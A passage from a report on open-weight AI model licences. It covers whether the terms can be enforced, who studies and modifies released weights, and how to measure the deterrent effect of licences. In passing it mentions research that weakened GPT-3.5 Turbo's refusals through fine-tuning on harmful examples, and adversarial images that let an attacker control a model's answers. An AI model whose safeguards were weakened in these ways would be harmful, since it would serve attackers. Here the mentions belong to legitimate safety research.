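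American developers also face the problem of pre-emption. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996, in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, one federal appeals court enforced a contract because it bound only the parties. In 2022, another rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics site, that Google had broken its terms by copying transcriptions of songs that Genius did not own. A ban on commercial copying of uncopyrighted weights looks quite similar to Genius's terms.

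Courts would probably enforce some terms more readily than others. Henderson and Lemley point out that courts are less likely to override a contract that includes a promise to pay, so Moonshot's revenue-sharing agreements are more likely to be enforceable than a free research licence. Rules against building competing models are among the hardest to enforce because they also raise problems under competition law. Llama 2's output clause, which on paper restricted much alignment research, might never have been enforceable.

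### What courts and developers have done

The clearest ruling on a model's own legal status comes from China. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, sued the company behind a rival app, B612, over Douyin's model for turning pictures of people into comic-style images. On March 31, 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a ruling in Douyin's favour, according to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025). The court protected the model under unfair-competition law but not under copyright law. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes the wrong as unauthorised use of the model's structure and parameters.

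The ruling supports the view that weights lack copyright, but it also gives developers another way to sue. MiniMax might be able to use this route in China against a cloud company that sells M2.7 without permission, but it would be much less useful against a university or a safety firm that doesn't compete with it. The case did not involve a public licence, so it does not show whether a Chinese court would enforce one.

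Two European cases concern a different question, whether a model contains other people's work. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that the model was not itself an "infringing copy", and the case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026). A Munich court took nearly the opposite view of OpenAI's models, which could reproduce song lyrics almost word for word. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reported that the ruling was not yet final. If the Munich court is right, songwriters hold rights in some models, and the developer's licence cannot grant those rights to users. Neither case decides whether the developer owns the rest of the model.

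Developers have rarely tested their terms. The takedown notices that Meta sent after the LLaMA 1 leak were copyright claims, and Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. As of December 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its terms of use, though some had suspended accounts. They thought the use of image generators to make fake nude pictures would have been a perfect test case. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that offered this, but under public law and not on behalf of the models' developers.

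Courts enforce free licences for ordinary software. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, an American appeals court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable through copyright. In 2024 a French court awarded substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange for breaking an open-source licence. These cases show that developers can give software away and still enforce the licence conditions, but in both cases the software was protected by copyright.

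### Who takes the terms seriously

A licence that might not hold up in court can still deter people who don't want to risk a lawsuit. If a company's lawyers see a 1% chance of a dispute that would cost $2 million, the expected cost is $20,000, which could easily be more than a small safety study is worth to the company. A student might face the same legal risk on paper, but a developer is unlikely to spend that much on suing a student.

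Large organisations also employ people to read licence terms. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) advises businesses that, for many of them, the licence is the first legal issue to consider with an open-weight model, ahead of copyright and regulation. A company may also need to promise its customers that it has the rights to everything it sells, and it may want to keep a good relationship with the developer. Like Llama 2's output clause, non-commercial terms therefore probably discourage for-profit safety firms and the safety teams of large companies more than they discourage people who intend to misuse a model.

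Some academic researchers do pay attention to licence terms. The appendix to *One Offset, Many Models* (2026), a study of models' weights, lists each model's licence. It marks as used for analysis only one model with a non-commercial licence and several with no licence, and the study redistributes no weights. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which looks for signs of truthfulness inside models, used a small Qwen model under a non-commercial research licence. It comes with code and overall results but no weights or adapters, and warns readers to check each base model's terms before sharing anything derived from it. Both teams could do their experiments, but other researchers cannot download any models they modified. The teams may have had other reasons for not releasing weights.

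The evidence that companies are more careful with licences than individuals is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that companies put a licence on their own models more often than individuals did, but this doesn't show how companies treat other people's work. The 2026 audit found that even prominent organisations usually left out the licence text. Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, a less reliable source, says that in March 2026 two large companies released products built on Chinese open-weight models without including the proper credit or licence file.

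None of these studies measures deterrence. They examine existing models and programs, so they miss projects that a legal department stopped. Henderson and Lemley say that restrictive terms discourage good-faith research, which is plausible, but they offer this as a reason for courts not to enforce the terms and do not estimate how much research has been lost.

Researchers could use a change of licence to measure whether the terms keep authors from using a model. Google moved from its own terms to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4, for example, so they could compare how often company and university authors used Gemma before and after. If the company share rose by more than it did for similar models whose licences stayed the same, the old terms had probably been keeping some company authors away. Asking safety firms which models their lawyers had turned down would be cheaper, and could also cover models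 whose licences never changed.

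## Who studies and modifies released weights

Published papers are the best evidence of who needs a model's weights and for what. In October 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) released a study of papers whose authors could not have done their work through an API. The papers date from 2019 to 2024, before the release of MiniMax M2.7 and Kimi K3.

### What researchers did with the weights

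Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, studied eight model families: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon, Mistral, Phi-3 and two generations of Qwen. They chose popular models that did well on a public leaderboard, but relaxed these criteria to include Qwen. For each family, they searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers with the model's name in the title or abstract, then reviewed the 100 most cited, or all those with at least two citations if there were fewer than 100.

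The study excluded papers that only mentioned or prompted a model, since prompting requires only an API. For papers that fine-tuned a model, it assessed whether the authors could have used OpenAI's fine-tuning service instead. Usually they could not, because the service offers few training methods, limits the amount of data and hides what changes inside the model. Some papers didn't give enough detail to tell.

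This left 258 of the 557 papers. Sixteen were duplicates, because some papers appeared under more than one family.

| What the researchers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned a model | 67% |
| Examined its internals | 27% |
| Compressed it | 27% |
| Modified it in some other way | 16% |
| Continued its general training on large amounts of text | 8% |
| Combined models | 8% |
| Tested hardware | 1% |

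Many papers did several of these things, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

The study recorded what researchers did to a model but not why, so it gives no figure for safety work. Much of the fine-tuning was meant to make models better at subjects such as chemistry or Chinese, but the sample also includes safety research. One team in Singapore found layers in Llama 2 and Mistral models that were critical for safety, and edited them to make the models harder to jailbreak. Another team designed images that let an attacker control a model's answers more than 80% of the time.

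Miller and colleagues looked at 129 papers that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and all of them relied on prompting. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned OpenAI's older models through its API. Fine-tuning through an API allows some safety research. For instance, one team weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on a handful of harmful examples, but could not look inside the model to see what had changed.

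### Company authors and their university partners

Universities contributed to 87% of the CSET papers and companies to 50%. About 35% had authors from both, so roughly 15% had a company author but no university author.

A clause that excludes company staff, like the one in Mistral's Research License, would therefore put up to half of such papers in question. About seven in ten of those papers would be joint work with a university, so the clause would divide many research teams that include both university and company staff.

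Half is an upper limit, since a team could have only its university members run the model. The company's researchers could still help design the experiments and write the paper, although the project might lose the use of the company's computers. Some company authors work for the model's developer and so don't need a licence. In one of the papers, for example, Meta researchers increased the amount of text that Llama 2 could handle at once.

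The figures may also understate how much company research a clause would affect. Universities publish more of their work than companies do, and Miller and colleagues think this is probably the main reason there were so many academic authors. A safety firm that tests a model for a client and keeps the report private would not appear in the sample.

Llama 2 and Llama 3 account for 108 of the 258 papers, and their licences let nearly all companies use them. The study therefore mostly shows who used models that companies were allowed to use. If the Llama terms had been stricter, some company researchers might have switched to another model, and others might have ignored the licence.

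### Downloads and derivative models

Many people who modify models never write a paper, but some of them upload the results to Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. By March 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times and Llama models 476 million times.

Derivative models give a better idea of who is modifying weights. Lambert and Brand counted those with more than five downloads, excluding copies that only change the file format. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Hugging Face (2026) reports more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, more than Google's and Meta's combined. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports 27,000 derivatives for Llama and 6,000 for DeepSeek.

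MiniMax and Moonshot had far fewer users. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, a post from Interconnects, where Lambert and Brand work, used data up to the end of 2025 and compared the adoption of such newer developers to "a rounding error". MiniMax M2.1 had 372,000 downloads in its first 90 days. Moonshot did much better in 2026 with Kimi K2.5, which had 10.4 million downloads over the same period.

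The download history that Longpre and colleagues assembled covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For a sample of the most popular models, they also recorded what kind of person or organisation had uploaded each one:

| Who uploaded the model | Share of downloads, 2022 and earlier | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individuals with no stated affiliation | 16.5% | 38.7% |
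| Online communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Individuals and online communities often adapt or compress models that companies trained. Independent researchers and hobbyists therefore do much of the published modification, though most of it is unrelated to safety. These figures describe the people who upload models, and the published data do not identify those who download them.

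Three groups that repackage models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. Their versions are often compressed, so they probably help researchers with modest computers. A licence that stops companies from distributing derivatives, as Mistral's Research License does, could reduce the supply of these versions even for universities allowed to use the model.

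### Which models appear in papers

Two studies from 2026 count the models that researchers used. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) examined 74,029 papers published since 2018 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive for language processing research. They used a language model to list every model each paper's authors ran, then checked a sample by hand and found the lists about 95% accurate.

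In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) found 157,446 papers across all academic fields, from January 2023 to June 2026, whose authors used a language model. Dunivin separated papers that used one model family from those that used several. An author who compares ten models will include most of the well-known ones, so papers that use a single family are better evidence of what researchers prefer.

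| Developer or family | ACL papers, 2018 to June 2026 | Single-family papers, first half of 2026 | Multi-family papers, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (Llama) | 15,126 | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 8,788 | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Mistral | 5,359 | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| Google (Gemma) | 4,372 | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek | 3,815 | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Not among the top five | 0.1% | 4.8% |

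The ACL column counts all of a developer's open-weight models, while the other columns count only the family in brackets. Meta's models appear in about two thirds of the ACL papers that used any open-weight model, which reflects Llama's early lead. Qwen has overtaken it in the 2026 figures. In the first half of 2026, 19 papers used only Kimi models, while 1,382 included Kimi in a comparison.

Most of this research uses small models. In the ACL papers that gave a size, the median open-weight model had 8 billion parameters. Use of the largest models is concentrated in fewer institutions. Dong and colleagues measured this concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 if every institution has an equal share of the use and close to 1 if a single institution has nearly all of it. In 2026 the index was about 0.82 for open-weight models of up to 10 billion parameters and 0.90 for those above 70 billion.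 This gap has lasted for years, and the most likely explanation is the cost of hardware.

Neither study reports separate figures for safety research, and nobody seems to have published a count of interpretability papers by model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, has a long table listing the part of the model each paper examined and the method it used, but not which model it was. Dong and colleagues have made their data public, so someone could count the models used in the ACL papers on interpretability. For now, the closest figure is CSET's 27% for examining internals, which includes work unrelated to safety.

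### Do researchers avoid restrictive licences?

Paper counts don't suggest that restrictive terms kept most researchers away. Llama became the most used open-weight family in language research even though, until July 2024, Meta banned using Llama's outputs to improve other models. Most of that research needed only the right to run or fine-tune Llama, which the licence gave to almost everyone.

Licences alone do not seem to explain Qwen's rise, although Alibaba released most of its Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Meta's share of derivatives peaked in August 2024, a month after the company lifted its ban on using outputs, and then fell under the looser terms. If licences had been the main influence, Llama's share should have grown.

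Several other things changed at the same time. Interconnects argues that people adopt Chinese open models mainly because they are the most capable, and lists licences among the "second order issues". Alibaba releases new models often and in many sizes, including small ones that run on a single graphics card. Meta released few models after Llama 3, and Llama 4 had no version as small as the popular 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

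The available research tools also affect which model researchers choose. In 2024 Google released Gemma Scope, a large set of trained tools for examining the internals of Gemma 2. These could save an interpretability team months of work, so the team might choose Gemma 2 despite a use policy that forbids getting around its safety filters. Researchers also keep using older models in new papers so that they can compare their results with earlier ones.

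Location also has a strong influence on model choice. Dunivin estimated how likely papers using a single model family were to use each kind of model in 2026, adjusting for research field. The probability of using a Chinese open-weight family was 37.1% for papers from Chinese institutions and 9.2% for papers with no observed link to China. For other open-weight families, it was 15.0% for papers from Chinese institutions and 18.5% for those with no observed link. Researchers in China did not use more open-weight models from other countries, which suggests that valuing openness more does not by itself explain the difference. Dunivin did not test the effect of licences, and says the data cannot separate the effects of performance, price, language and institutional support.

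It is more informative to compare models from one developer that have different licences, because their quality, release date and tools are more alike. Alibaba put most of the Qwen2.5 generation under Apache 2.0, but released the 3-billion-parameter versions under a non-commercial research licence. Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x22B under Apache 2.0 in April 2024 and Mistral Large 2 under its Research License three months later. Lambert and Brand list total downloads for all of these as of May 2026:

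| Model | Licence | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 175.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Non-commercial | 89.4 million |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 133.8 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | Non-commercial | 80.0 million |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 64.6 million |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | Apache 2.0 | 6.1 million |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407 | Non-commercial | 5.0 million |

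Qwen's non-commercial text model had fewer downloads than the versions just above and below it in size, as one would expect if the licence put people off. But among Qwen's models that also process images (marked VL), the non-commercial one had more downloads than the larger Apache-licensed one. Mistral's two models had fairly similar download counts.

Downloads also vary widely between models with the same licence. In the later Qwen3 generation, all under Apache 2.0, the 0.6-billion-parameter model had 108 million downloads and the 1.7-billion-parameter model had 39 million. Any effect of the non-commercial term on Qwen2.5 downloads is smaller than this difference.

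Automated software inflates these raw counts, and they can't show whether companies avoided the non-commercial models while universities and hobbyists took their place. Even so, given these counts, a non-commercial licence is unlikely to drive away most users.

### Comparing models before and after a licence change

A before-and-after comparison like the one suggested for Gemma would isolate a licence's effect better than these download counts do. MiniMax's M2.5 and M2.7 would suit such a comparison fairly well, because they are about the same size and came out two months apart, but only M2.7 forbids commercial use without permission.

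Someone could compare M2.5 and M2.7 by counting the derivatives uploaded in each model's first eight weeks, excluding simple format conversions. Comparing totals on a single date would be misleading because M2.5 had more time to accumulate derivatives. Eight weeks is a sensible period because M2.5's would end just as M2.7 came out. It should also capture most of the activity, since Hugging Face reports that engagement with a new open model lasts about six weeks on average.

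Interest in open models might rise or fall over those months for other reasons, so the comparison also needs a control: two successive models from another developer that kept the same licence. The calculation is then:

licence effect = (M2.7 derivatives ÷ M2.5 derivatives) ÷ (newer control derivatives ÷ older control derivatives)

In an invented example, companies uploaded 40 derivatives of M2.5 and 20 of M2.7, while their derivatives of the control models fell from 50 to 45. The result is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, so companies made 44% fewer derivatives than expected. If university derivatives fell by 10% both for MiniMax's models (from 30 to 27) and for the control models, the result for universities would be 1, or no effect. A drop relative to the control models among companies but not universities would be good evidence that the licence was responsible, because a weaker model should put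 off both.

The actual counts might be too small to support this comparison. If companies had uploaded ten derivatives of M2.5 and five of M2.7, chance could easily explain the difference. Many people also upload from personal accounts, and company staff have an extra reason to do so when the licence forbids commercial use. Some of the apparent drop could therefore come from staff switching to personal accounts.

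MiniMax loosened its terms again with M3. If company derivatives fell with M2.7 and recovered with M3, the two changes together would be stronger evidence of the licence's effect than either alone. The comparison would still be imperfect, because M3 is larger and also handles images and video.

Kimi K2.6 and K3 would be harder to compare. K3 is nearly three times the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the K2 series, and fewer people can afford to fine-tune it, so it could have far fewer derivatives than K2.6 even if the licence had no effect. Moonshot's new restriction applies mainly to large hosting companies, so it would be better to compare how many of them offer each model, what they charge and whether they allow fine-tuning. Even then, some hosts may have turned K3 down because of its size rather than its licence.

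The published figures are not enough for either comparison. The detailed results from Lambert and Brand cover MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2.5, which came before the changes. Both studies of research papers stop in June 2026, a month before Moonshot released K3's weights and less than three months after MiniMax released M2.7. A researcher would have to collect new download and derivative counts from Hugging Face and wait for more papers to appear.

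For papers, the researcher could compare the share of M2.5 papers that have a company author with the share for M2.7, as suggested for Gemma, and use CSET's 50% as a rough guide to what is normal. The researcher should exclude papers that list both models, since their authors may have used M2.7 only through a host.
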